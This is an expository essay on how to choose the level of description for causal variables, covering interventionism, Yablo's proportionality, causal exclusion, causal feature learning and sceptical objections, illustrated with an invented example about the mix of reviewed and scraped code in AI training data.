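# Choosing the right level of description for causal variables in multi-level systems

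## Interventions, variables and levels of description

Most systems have more than one causal description. A doctor can attribute a patient's heart disease to high total cholesterol or to a high level of one kind of cholesterol, and a chemist could describe the individual molecules. Philosophers of science study how to choose among such descriptions, as do researchers in causal modelling, a field spanning statistics and computer science that represents causes and effects with equations. The choice matters in practice because a causal claim can be true at one level of detail and misleading at another.

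Suppose an engineer is about to change how much computer code goes into the training data in a large system for training AI models. AI wrote most of the system's own software, and nobody on the team has read all of it. Such software is now common. AI generates 75 percent of Google's new code, which its engineers then review, up from 25 percent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The engineer needs some idea of what the change will do. That idea could be one sentence about the total amount of code, a longer account that treats different kinds of code separately, or a trace through every function that reads the setting. How much detail the engineer needs depends on what a cause is and on what happens to the effect when a description leaves details out.

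### Causal models and interventions

A causal variable is a feature of a system that can take at least two values and can stand as cause or effect. A causal model consists of a set of causal variables together with equations that give the value of each variable in terms of the variables it directly depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. With the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the model comes down to three variables:

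- Gas level = 3 (high)
- Flame = Gas level
- Meat cooked = Flame

A flame of 3 gives well-done meat, and a flame of 1 gives rare meat.

An intervention sets a variable to a value without altering the effect by any other route. The usual notation, do(X = x), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To work out the result of do(Flame = 1), we replace the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations alone. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because no equation makes it depend on the flame. The encyclopedia's example of such an intervention is pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. The same scheme applies to programs and neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats a computation as a causal model and an intervention as a constant that overrides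 the function computing one of its variables.

Setting a value differs from observing it. A cook who sees a low flame can infer that the gas is low, but not if the cook has just set the flame low by other means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the classic example of a barometer. Air pressure affects both the barometer reading and the weather, so a falling reading predicts a storm, but moving the dial by hand doesn't cause one.

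On the interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward set out in 2003, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in at least some background circumstances. The intervention need not be one that anyone can carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, for example, although no one can adjust it. Woodward places four conditions on an intervention on X with respect to Y. It alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens when handing out a pill helps patients through a placebo effect and the drug does nothing. It must not come from something that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave Y's other causes unchanged, apart from those on the path through X. All four conditions use causal language, so the account explains some causal claims in terms of others and does not reduce causation to anything more basic. The size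 of a causal effect is the value of Y under do(X = x) minus its value under do(X = x′) in the same background circumstances.

The account places few restrictions on variables. Franklin-Hall (2014) points out in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that anything that can take at least two values qualifies. The total amount of code in the training data and the exact list of files are both variables in this sense. If intervening on each would change the test score, both are causes of it.

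### Three senses of "level"

People use the word "level" for several things. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward doubts that one consistent account covers them all. Three of these uses are relevant to the engineer's problem.

A variable's grain is how finely it divides the possible states of a system. A speedometer and a warning light that comes on above 30 miles per hour both track a car's speed, but the speedometer has the finer grain. From here on, "high-level" and "low-level" variables describe the same part of a system, and each low-level state fixes the high-level value but not the reverse. For example, the light is on at 50 miles per hour, but it is also on at many other speeds.

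"Level" is also used for wholes and parts. Biologists, for example, place cells at a higher level than the molecules they contain. This relation holds between things, but causes and effects on the interventionist account are variables. Woodward shows why the difference matters with a case from neuroscience. Ion channels are parts of a nerve cell's membrane, yet the voltage across the whole membrane changes how well they conduct. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley confirmed this with a device that held the membrane at a voltage they chose. The voltage belongs to the whole and the conductance to a part, but an experimenter can set each independently of the other, so neither is a coarse description of the other. Franklin-Hall likewise separates questions of grain from the choice of whether to explain a car's acceleration by the pedal alone or to include the engine parts in between. Including them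 adds intermediate variables but doesn't change the grain of the pedal variable.

Software engineers use "level", or "layer", in a different sense. A training script calls a library, the library calls a driver, and the driver sends instructions to a chip. Each layer provides a fixed set of operations to the layer above, and a programmer can use them without knowing how the layer carries them out. A computation can also be described in more or less detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. It has numerous implementations. One of them, Adam, specifies a particular schedule for the steps, and a working copy of Adam must also specify a learning rate, which scales them. "Adam" is therefore a coarse description of what the working copy does. A driver is in a lower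 layer than the training script, and a fault in it can ruin the training run, but the driver is not a description of the script.

### Rival descriptions and distinct causes

Franklin-Hall distinguishes two ways in which explanations of one event can differ. Explanations differ horizontally when they cite variables that can vary independently. For example, a wet road and an angry driver may both have caused a crash, and the road could have been wet or dry whether the driver was angry or serene. Explanations differ vertically when they cite variables that track the same feature of the world at different grains. For example, one explanation of the crash cites a speed of 50 miles per hour and another cites a speed above 30. A car can't travel at 50 without exceeding 30, so the two speeds are rival descriptions of one cause. Franklin-Hall adds that many real scientific explanations differ in both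 ways.

The two kinds of disagreement call for different experiments. Suppose the test score falls after the engineer's change, and one colleague blames the extra code while another blames a new driver installed the same day. The engineer can try every combination of old and new data with old and new driver, and may find that both mattered. Suppose instead that the colleagues disagree over whether to blame "more code" or "more code of a certain kind". The engineer can't vary the total while fixing the amount of every kind of code, but can hold the total fixed and swap one kind for another. Woodward uses this kind of swap to test whether a high-level variable is enough. If an intervention sets the high-level variable to a value, and every low-level change consistent with that value leaves the effect unchanged, then an explanation can omit the low-level detail without losing anything. This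 result holds only for that effect. For example, temperature may be enough to explain the pressure of a gas, but explaining its specific heat takes quantum mechanics.

### Realisations and ambiguous interventions

A realisation of a high-level variable's value is any low-level state that gives the variable that value. A vast number of molecular arrangements, for example, realise the same temperature in a gas. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) gives the example of a 30-hertz neural rhythm. The exact firing times of all the neurons determine whether the rhythm is present, but an intervention that produces the rhythm may not determine when each neuron fires.

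An intervention is ambiguous if it sets a high-level variable but leaves open which realisation results. Spirtes and Scheines introduced the idea in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their invented example, HDL cholesterol tends to prevent heart disease and LDL cholesterol tends to cause it. Each can be low or high, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. If a doctor asks what would happen if a patient's total cholesterol were set to medium, Spirtes and Scheines accept as honest answers both figures together, a weighted mixture of them, or "can't tell". They object only to presenting one of the two figures as the whole truth, which they observe a randomised trial would do. The drug in the trial would shift HDL and LDL in some particular way, and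 the data would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might have the opposite effect on the heart.

They then change the numbers so that both realisations of "medium" give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. The intervention is as ambiguous as before, but its effect on heart disease is now determinate, meaning that it is the same whichever realisation the intervention produces. An intervention can have a determinate effect on one variable but not on another. In the same model, a second disease depends on HDL alone, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so setting total cholesterol to medium has no determinate effect on that disease.

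Many of the variables that social scientists study are totals of this sort. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, list years of education, gross domestic product and caloric intake, and argue that any causal claim about such a total presupposes some distribution over its realisations, usually an unstated one. In the simplest linear case, suppose that one unit of component j changes the outcome by βⱼ, and that raising the total by one unit raises component j by dⱼ on average, where the dⱼ add up to 1. The average effect of the rise is then

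β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₖdₖ.

The effect of adding one unit depends on how that unit is split, unless all the βⱼ are equal.

Writers disagree about how often effects are determinate, and about what follows when they are not. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that everyday causal talk often concerns coarse variables for which it matters a great deal how one intervenes. Woodward thinks that full independence from low-level detail is a limiting case, but perhaps not as rare as some philosophers suppose. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of examples. Woodward's gases and membranes average over vast numbers of similar parts, whereas cholesterol and schooling add together a few things that act differently. Woodward is also stricter, and does not count a high-level variable as a cause unless all or almost all realisations of a given value have the same effect. Tsao and colleagues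 keep the causal claim in such cases, but require whoever makes it to say how the components will change.

### The data-mix example

A small invented case lets us compare these positions with exact numbers. An engineer trains a model on *a* units of code reviewed by programmers and *b* units of unreviewed code scraped from the web. Each amount can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine low-level states (a, b). The high-level variable is the total, defined as T = a + b. The two amounts make up the total rather than cause it, so no experiment could change the total without changing at least one of them.

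| Total T | Realisations (a, b) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |
| 3 | (2, 1), (1, 2) |
| 4 | (2, 2) |

After training, the engineer gives the model a test. Everything else about the training run stays fixed and there is no random noise, so the two amounts settle the score. They do so by one of two rules:

- Even rule: score = 40 + 10(a + b)
- Uneven rule: score = 40 + 10a − 5b

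The even rule adds 10 points for each unit of code, reviewed or scraped. The uneven rule adds 10 points for each unit of reviewed code and subtracts 5 for each unit of scraped code. Two units of reviewed code and one of scraped code therefore score 70 under the even rule and 55 under the uneven rule. The two rules follow a cholesterol example in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020), in which disease depends on the sum of the two kinds of cholesterol in one model and on the difference between them in the other.

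### Four views on choosing a level

There are four competing views on which variables the engineer should use. On the proportionality view, which Stephen Yablo introduced and Woodward adapted to interventionism, the description of a cause should include all the detail that matters for its effect and no more. Sceptics, drawing largely on Franklin-Hall's arguments, hold that causal facts alone favour no level, so any preference for one must rest on something else. Others, including the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, use information theory to measure the fit between cause and effect at each level, then compare the results. On the causal abstraction view, which builds on the formal work in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), any level is sound as long as interventions on the high-level model and the corresponding interventions on the low-level model have matching effects.

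## The view that a cause should be as coarse as its effect allows

Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon that pecks at red targets of any shade and at no others. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, we could say that she pecked because it was red or because it was scarlet. Both words fit the target, but "scarlet" wrongly suggests that she might have ignored a crimson one. "Coloured" is too broad, since she ignores green targets.

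### Yablo's definitions

Yablo later made the idea precise with four definitions, which Rubenstein sets out in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*. They concern more and less specific versions of a property, such as scarlet and red.

- C **screens off** C* from an effect E if E would still have occurred had C occurred without C*.
- C is **enough** for E if C screens off every more specific version of itself.
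- C is **required** for E if no more general version of C screens it off.
- C is **proportional** to E if it is both enough and required.

To find out whether red screens off scarlet, imagine a target that is red but not scarlet, such as a crimson one. Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. To find out whether coloured screens off red, imagine a green target. Sophie would not have pecked, so it does not. Only red turns out to be proportional to the pecking:

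| Property | Enough? | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Yes: Sophie pecks at every shade of scarlet | No: red screens it off |
| Red | Yes: Sophie pecks at every shade of red | Yes: she pecks at nothing that is not red |
| Coloured | No: she ignores green targets | Yes: she would not peck at a colourless target |

Readers disagree about how strong Yablo's claim was. Woodward, in *Proportionality*, takes him to hold that "the scarlet colour caused Sophie to peck" is false. But Harbecke (2021), in *Causal Proportionality as an Ontic and Epistemic Concept*, quotes a milder remark from Yablo's 1992 paper: "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred".

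The idea also helps with a puzzle about causal chains. A dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so the terrorist presses a detonator with the left hand, and a bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press and the press caused the explosion, yet few people would say that the bite caused the explosion. Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports a solution from Neil McDonnell. The bite explains why the terrorist used the left hand, but a press with either hand would have set off the bomb, so no single event is both the effect of the bite and the proportional cause of the explosion. Rubenstein adds that this does not solve every such puzzle. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking seems proportional to the survival, but we would not say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

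### Mental causation

Yablo used proportionality mainly in a debate about whether mental states have physical effects. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit and then does so. A pattern of firing neurons realises the intention and is sufficient for the movement. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued from what he called the exclusion principle: if one property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that depends on it can cause that effect. This would mean that the neural pattern moved the monkey's arm and the intention did not.

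Yablo replied that the intention is related to the neural pattern as red is to scarlet, so the neural pattern is too specific to be the proportional cause. However, *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that the relation between mental and physical states lacks several features of the relation between colours and their shades. One missing feature is that different shades of one colour must be incompatible with each other.

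List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, defend the same conclusion without the comparison. They count a property F as a cause of a property G if two conditions hold across all relevantly similar situations: G is present whenever F is present, and G is absent whenever F is absent. Suppose patients recover if and only if they take at least 150 milligrams of a drug, and one patient takes exactly 150 and recovers. The cause of the recovery is then a dose of at least 150 milligrams. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first condition because a patient who takes 100 does not recover. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second because 200 would also have worked.

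They apply these conditions to experiments in which Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 percent accuracy. Many different sequences of firing give the same average rate, so many neural patterns can realise one intention. If the exact pattern had not occurred, another pattern realising the same intention probably would have, and the monkey would still have reached. The exact pattern therefore fails the second condition, while the intention meets both.

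List and Menzies prove that when a high-level property causes an effect, it excludes its low-level realisation as a cause if and only if the effect would still have occurred under some small change in the realisation. If every such change would have removed the effect, the high-level property and its realisation are both causes. A low-level cause can also exclude a high-level one. If Sophie pecked only at crimson targets, crimson rather than red would be the cause. Whether the exclusion principle holds therefore depends on the system, and we cannot settle it by analysing the concept of a cause.

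The data-mix example shows exclusion in both directions. The effect here is a score of at least 60, and all nine combinations of code count as relevantly similar. Under the even rule, a model trained on one unit of each kind of code reaches 60 because the total is at least 2. The exact mix is not a cause, since two units of reviewed code and no scraped code would also have reached 60. Under the uneven rule, two units of reviewed code and no scraped code is the only combination that reaches 60, so the exact mix is the cause and a total of at least 2 is not.

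Kim would not accept this as a refutation, because he thinks a cause must produce its effect, not merely make a difference to it. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production well enough, and that sufficiency cannot stand in for it. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but it doesn't cause that. Rubenstein points out that an opponent can grant that the neural pattern makes no difference in this sense and still argue that its sufficiency for the movement makes the intention irrelevant. Other philosophers, whom *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* calls conciliationists, accept both the intention and its realisation as causes and do not object to having both. The dispute matters less to someone choosing an intervention, since the variables worth changing are those that make a difference to the effect.

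### Woodward's formulations

Woodward applies proportionality to causal variables and the relations between them. Under his 2010 condition (P), the description of a cause should convey accurate information about the conditions under which each alternative state of the effect would occur, and nothing else, so that different values of the cause always go with different values of the effect.

Rubenstein divides the condition into three requirements and illustrates them with a platform that collapses under any weight above 1,000 kilograms. A variable with only the values "1,600 kilograms" and "800 kilograms" is not exhaustive, because it omits all other weights. A variable with the values "1,600 kilograms" and "some other weight" is exhaustive but inaccurate, because 1,200 kilograms would also break the platform. The exact weight is exhaustive and accurate but not parsimonious, because thousands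 of its values have the same result. A variable that records only whether the weight is above 1,000 kilograms meets all three requirements.

Woodward reformulated proportionality in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), in reply to critics including Franklin-Hall. His 2021 book *Causation with a Human Face* develops the new version, in which a causal claim can fail in two ways. It can be false because it asserts a dependence that does not exist, as "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured" does. It can also omit a real dependence that it ought to represent, as "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet" omits her response to other reds. Omission comes in degrees, so proportionality does too. A claim that covered scarlet and crimson would omit less than a claim about scarlet alone, and both could be true.

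Woodward's new version no longer requires parsimony. Hitchcock illustrates the consequence in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* with a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that can hold 20 pounds. One explanation gives the exact weight, together with a rule that pictures above 20 pounds fall and lighter ones stay up. The rule supplies what "32 pounds" leaves out, so the explanation is neither false nor incomplete. It satisfies the new version as fully as an explanation that says only that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. Likewise, the even rule written out for all nine combinations of code satisfies it as fully as the rule written for the five totals.

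This form of proportionality permits high-level variables but does not require them, and Woodward accepts that result. Rubenstein reports that Woodward also observes that a complete explanation in terms of fundamental physics is never available in practice, so the most proportional explanation anyone can give is always a high-level one. But this observation is about the limits of our knowledge, so it matters less when the low-level description is available, as it is to our engineer, who can easily count both kinds of code.

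### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward's test for whether a high-level variable is good enough, as described earlier, is to fix its value and swap the low-level details. If no swap changes the effect, he calls the details conditionally irrelevant to it. Let H be the high-level variable, L the low-level variable and Y the effect. The condition is that

P(Y | do(L = l)) = P(Y | do(L = l′))

whenever l and l′ are realisations of the same value of H. In other words, every value of H has a determinate effect on Y.

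Detail can be irrelevant in this sense and still be a cause. Under the even rule, adding a unit of scraped code raises the score by 10 points, so the amount of scraped code is a cause of the score. But if we fix the total at 3, replacing one unit of reviewed code with one of scraped code leaves the score at 70. Under the uneven rule, the same replacement lowers the score from 55 to 40, so the total alone doesn't determine the score.

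In his reply to Hitchcock, Woodward notes that conditional irrelevance may hold only approximately, as with the pressure of a dilute gas. He adds that there may be nothing wrong with also giving the molecules' positions and momenta, even though they aren't needed for the explanation.

### Causal feature learning

Woodward's test applies to a high-level variable that someone has already proposed. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed a machine-learning framework for finding such variables, called causal feature learning, at first for computer vision. For example, a self-driving car receives an image as thousands of pixel values and stops if the image shows a red traffic light. The researchers wanted to recover the high-level cause, the red light, from the pixels and the car's behaviour.

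Their definition starts from the low-level states and groups them by what they do. Two states x₁ and x₂ belong together if and only if

P(Y = y | do(x₁)) = P(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every value y of the effect.

Each group then becomes one value of the high-level variable. In the pigeon's case, the low-level states could be the hues on a colour wheel, numbered from 0 to 360 degrees. Every red hue makes Sophie peck and no other hue does, so the high-level variable has two values, red and not red.

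The data-mix example has nine low-level states, and the score takes the place of the pecking:

| Score | States (a, b) under the even rule | States (a, b) under the uneven rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | | (0, 2) |
| 35 | | (0, 1) |
| 40 | (0, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 2) |
| 45 | | (1, 1) |
| 50 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (2, 2) |
| 55 | | (2, 1) |
| 60 | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 70 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | |
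| 80 | (2, 2) | |

The even rule gives five groups, one for each value of the total T. The uneven rule gives seven, and models with different totals can be in the same group. For example, the model trained on no code is grouped with the model trained on one unit of reviewed code and two of scraped code, because both score 40.

The definition assumes that each low-level state has a well-defined effect, and applying it directly requires knowing what those effects are. An engineer who had trained all nine models could read the groups from the table, but by then would have little need for them in prediction.

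### The coarsest variable with determinate effects

Fang and Zhang, in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, combine Yablo's definitions with causal feature learning. They show that Yablo's "enough", restated in terms of interventions and probabilities, means the same as having a determinate effect. If red is enough for pecking, it screens off every more specific colour, down to each exact hue, so all the red hues must have the same effect. Conversely, if all the red hues have the same effect, any smaller set of them has that effect too, so red screens off each such set.

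On this view, a proportional cause is a variable that has determinate effects and would lose them if it were any coarser. Under the even rule, the full description (a, b) has determinate effects, but so does T, which is coarser. Merging any two totals would put different scores under one value, as merging 2 and 3 would do with scores of 60 and 70. T is therefore the proportional cause of the score.

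Fang and Zhang prefer the coarsest variable because it makes causal claims more informative. They call X a determinate cause of Y if every value of X has a determinate effect on Y and at least two values have different effects. They then prove that if X is a determinate cause of Y, so is every finer version of X. Each value of X covers a group of states, and each value of a finer version covers all or part of one such group. All the states in a group have the same effect, so any part of the group has that effect too, and the finer variable has determinate effects. At least two groups have different effects, so any part of one differs in its effect from any part of the other, and the finer variable still makes a difference.

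The reverse does not hold, because merging groups can put states with different effects together. So a high-level claim of this kind entails the corresponding low-level claims, but not vice versa. For example, "The amounts of reviewed and scraped code are a determinate cause of the score" is true under both training rules, but "The total amount of code is a determinate cause of the score" is true only under the even rule. An engineer who learns the second claim can therefore rule out the uneven rule and work out all nine scores from five training runs, one for each total.

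This is an advantage only for short claims that name a cause and an effect. A complete list of the nine combinations and their scores entails that T has determinate effects, so it is at least as informative as any claim about T. Fang and Zhang restrict their argument to common types of causal statement and treat proportionality as one virtue among several. Relying on T also requires separate evidence that different mixes with the same total would score the same, which five runs with one mix for each total can't provide.

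### When several values have the same effect

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued against proportionality in 2012 with a simple mathematical case, which Woodward describes. Suppose Y depends on X through a function that sends both 3 and 22 to 6, and X is 3, so Y is 6. X's being 3 seems to have caused Y to be 6, but Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22. If a cause must be no more specific than its effect requires, we have to reject this apparently true causal claim.

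The uneven rule contains a similar case. A model trained on no code scores 40, and so does a model trained on one unit of reviewed code and two units of scraped code. It would be strange to deny that the absence of code caused the first model's score just because the second mix gives the same score.

Shapiro and Sober's objection succeeds against the view that only proportional causes are causes. List and Menzies could reply that 22 is too far from 3 to count as a relevantly similar value, but the truth of the causal claim would then depend on how we measure similarity. Woodward agrees with Shapiro and Sober that the claim about 3 is true, and he avoids the problem by making proportionality a matter of degree. The claim omits what happens at 22, which we can supply by stating the function. Fang and Zhang also do not make proportionality a condition for causation.

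The case also gives a reason to doubt that the proportional variable is always worth having. A variable that treats 3 and 22 as one value loses no information about Y, but it may be useless for anything else. Hitchcock prefers the picture's exact weight to a variable that records only whether it exceeds 20 pounds, because the weight also determines the shipping cost and whether one person can lift the picture. Woodward accepts that a model with several effects may need a finer variable than any one effect would need alone.

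### Is proportionality only a feature of language?

Thomas Bontly argued in 2005 that the preference for proportional causes comes from how people talk. Listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, a principle that the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge collapsed because a bolt snapped suddenly. Listeners will assume that the suddenness mattered, since otherwise the engineer had no reason to mention it. If a gradual snap would also have brought down the bridge, the statement is misleading, but Bontly holds that it may still be true. He concludes that proportionality has little to do with causation itself and can't be used to defend mental causes against Kim's argument.

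Rubenstein reports Cei Maslen's reply that the more specific statement may not be more informative. If a cause must be sufficient for its effect, "the bolt's snapping caused the collapse" implies that any kind of snap would have caused it, while "the bolt's snapping suddenly caused the collapse" does not. A speaker who mentions the suddenness therefore gives too little causal information rather than too much.

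Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, have since modelled mathematically how the preference could arise in conversation. In their version of the pigeon example, Alice and Bob see the pigeon peck at a scarlet target. Bob wants to buy more targets but doesn't know whether the pigeon also pecks at crimson or blue ones. It pecks at scarlet and crimson. If Alice says that the pigeon pecked because the target was red, Bob infers that blue won't work, since otherwise she would have said "coloured", and he buys the right targets. If she says "scarlet", he infers that only scarlet works and doesn't buy crimson ones.

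The model supports part of Bontly's case, because Bob's mistake comes from his expectations about what Alice would choose to say. But those expectations help him only because Alice's words carry information about which targets the pigeon would peck at, and that is a causal fact. Fang and Zhang accept that proportionality is pragmatic in the sense that it serves a purpose, but deny that it rests on conventions of speech. The engineer's case supports their view, because under the even rule five training runs are enough to find all nine scores, whether or not the engineer describes the result to anyone. Harding and colleagues would treat even a solitary investigator as preparing to answer a hypothetical listener, but the even rule saves training runs with or without a listener.

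There is little evidence on how far people's causal judgements follow proportionality. Woodward cites a series of experiments by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng (2000), which found that considerations of this kind strongly influence causal judgement. He knew of no other such experiments, and of none that had asked people about the pigeon example.

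## The view that causal facts alone favour no level

Sceptics doubt that causal facts could ever make "red" a better description of Sophie's target than "scarlet". They agree that people often prefer high-level explanations, but they attribute the preference to convenience, curiosity or some other interest. Some argue that if causal facts favour any level, they favour the lowest.

### The case for more detail

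Interventionists value causal explanations because they answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In early versions of the theory, the best explanation was the one that answered the most such questions. Franklin-Hall points out that high-level explanations do badly by this standard because they mention fewer of the features the effect depends on.

Suppose a model trained on one unit of each kind of code scores 60 under the even rule. An engineer who knows the score for every mix can say what any of the eight other mixes would have produced. A colleague who knows only the score for every total can say what the four other totals would have produced, and can work out the score for any mix by adding its two amounts, so the two descriptions do equally well. Under the uneven rule, the description by mix does better, because a total of 2 can go with a score of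 60, 45 or 30, and the total alone doesn't determine which.

The argument applies to any pair of levels. Each low-level state fixes the high-level value, so anyone who knows the effect of every low-level state can work out what the high-level description implies about that effect. Someone who knows only the high-level description can work out the effect of every low-level state only if each high-level value has a determinate effect. A high-level description can therefore be as informative about the effect as a complete low-level one, but not more informative.

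Part of Woodward's reply is that nobody can give a complete explanation in terms of fundamental physics. An explanation deserves credit only for the answers it actually gives, and saying that such an explanation exists is like saying that a theorem has a proof without producing the proof. This reply defends explanations in economics against those in physics, but it doesn't justify using the total amount of code instead of the nine scores, since anyone can write down the nine scores.

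### Multiple realisability and Sober's reply

The best-known argument for high-level explanation starts from multiple realisability, the fact that many different low-level states can realise one high-level state. Hilary Putnam's example was a square peg that won't go through a round hole. The two shapes explain why this happens with every rigid peg and hole of those shapes, whereas a description of the atoms in one peg hides what the pegs have in common. Jerry Fodor argued similarly that physics can't replace a science such as economics, because dollars, cheques and wampum are all money but have no interesting physical property in common.

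Elliott Sober replied in a 1999 paper, which *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective* (Ross 2020) examines closely. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer and different cigarettes contain different carcinogens. One smoker's cancer then has a molecular explanation that names the carcinogen responsible. That explanation is no worse because other chemicals may have caused other smokers' cancers. The smoker may not want to hear the "gory details", but Sober thinks the strongest objection to them is that they explain too much. High-level explanations cover more cases, while low-level explanations go deeper into each one, and Sober regards the choice between them as a matter of taste.

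Ross notes that Sober is less neutral than this sounds. Sober also holds that the smoke's chemical make-up produces the effect, and that physics could in principle explain every individual event that a higher-level science can explain. On that view, a low-level explanation is objectively more complete, even when nobody wants it.

Kim's exclusion principle leads to the stronger conclusion that the total amount of code can't cause the score, because the exact mix is sufficient for it. The principle is motivated by a worry about double causation. If the monkey's intention and its neural pattern both caused the reaching movement, the movement had two sufficient causes, like a death from two bullets, and it is hard to believe that every deliberate action does. Rubenstein observes in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* that showing that intentions make a difference is only half of an answer,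 because one must also explain why the apparent double causation is harmless. The comparison with bullets is doubtful, though, because either bullet could have missed while the other hit, whereas nobody could remove the intention and keep the neural pattern that realises it.

### Franklin-Hall's four variables

Franklin-Hall grants that variables at every level can be causes, so her argument doesn't rely on exclusion. She asks whether interventionism can ever rank a moderately high-level explanation first. The three steps of her argument compare four variables that might explain why Sophie pecked at a scarlet target. Sophie would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum.

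| Values of the cause variable | Changes match changes in pecking? | Covers all colours? | Covers other causes of pecking? | Holds under all background conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet / cyan | Yes | No | No | No |
| Red / not red | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Red, food, tickling or stimulation / none of these | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any full set of circumstances in which Sophie would peck / any other | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

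Scientists and ordinary speakers would choose the red variable. Each step of the argument shows that another variable does at least as well by a standard that seemed to favour the red one.

### Step one: scarlet or cyan

Defenders of proportionality usually compare "red or not red" with "scarlet or not scarlet", which clearly does worse because Sophie also pecks at crimson. Franklin-Hall instead compares "red or not red" with "scarlet or cyan". Sophie stops pecking when the target changes from scarlet to cyan and starts again when it changes back. Woodward's condition (P) from 2010 requires different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect, and both "red or not red" and "scarlet or cyan" satisfy it.

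We can build such a low-level variable for any event that has a cause. Its first value is the exact state that occurred, and its second is any other exact state that would have changed the outcome. Under the even rule, for example, "one unit of each kind rather than no code" explains why a model scored 60 rather than 40, and it satisfies (P) at least as well as "a total of 2 rather than 0" does.

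McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that a variable's values must cover all the relevant possibilities and must exclude one another. A paint chip could be beige or olive green, so the scarlet–cyan variable would sometimes have no value. McDonald allows one exception. If Sophie lives near a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, those two values cover every possibility, and the variable is a good one.

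Woodward's 2018 version of proportionality has a similar result. It counts omissions against a claim, and the scarlet–cyan variable omits what Sophie does with every other colour. Fang and Zhang, in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, compare the information in the two claims. If the difference between red and not red determines whether Sophie pecks, then so does the difference between scarlet and cyan. The reverse does not hold, because the claim about scarlet and cyan would also be true of a pigeon that pecked only at scarlet.

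These replies defeat step one, except as a criticism of the wording of (P), but they also give the sceptic some support. The scarlet–cyan variable ranks lower because it has gaps, not because it is too fine. A variable with a separate value for every hue is finer still but has no gaps, and it ranks equal to the red variable on Woodward's 2018 version. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, doubts that Woodward had to give up the preference for red here, but leaves the question open. Fang and Zhang keep the preference, but only for short claims that name a cause and an effect.

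### Step two: anything that would make a pigeon peck

Franklin-Hall argues that if a variable is better for having no gaps, the red variable is not the best choice. It covers every colour but leaves out food, tickling and electricity. The third variable in the table includes them, so the same standard ranks it higher. Yet "Sophie pecked because she saw something red, or someone fed her, tickled her or stimulated her cerebellum" is a worse explanation than one that mentions only red.

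The same problem arises in cases other than the pigeon. An ecologist might explain a shortage of rabbits by last year's boom in foxes. The standard would instead require "a boom in foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or disease, or an earthquake". Almost any event could have come about in several ways, so the standard almost always favours a description that gives very little information about what happened.

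Woodward answers by giving colour, food and tickling a separate variable each. Rubenstein lists the grounds for doing so, which are that the causes act along different pathways and that an experimenter can change any of them without changing the others. Rubenstein adds that Woodward still needs to say precisely what counts as one pathway or one intervention.

Franklin-Hall anticipated the use of several variables and raised two objections. First, the colour variable in such a model could again be "scarlet or cyan", as long as other variables filled the gaps. McDonald's rule applies to each variable separately, so it excludes this option. Second, once we allow models with many variables, the most detailed model will rank highest, since it will also describe the steps between the target and the peck. This objection has some force against anyone who wants a single best explanation, but adding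 Sophie's retina and nerves to the model doesn't affect whether we should describe the target as red or as scarlet.

Blanchard answers by appealing to the purpose of explanation. For interventionists, a good explanation identifies changes that would have prevented the outcome. We learn from "The target was red" that changing the target's colour would have prevented the pecking, but we can't tell what to change from "The target was red, or someone fed or tickled her". Blanchard accepts the long list as an answer to a different question, that of why pigeons peck in general.

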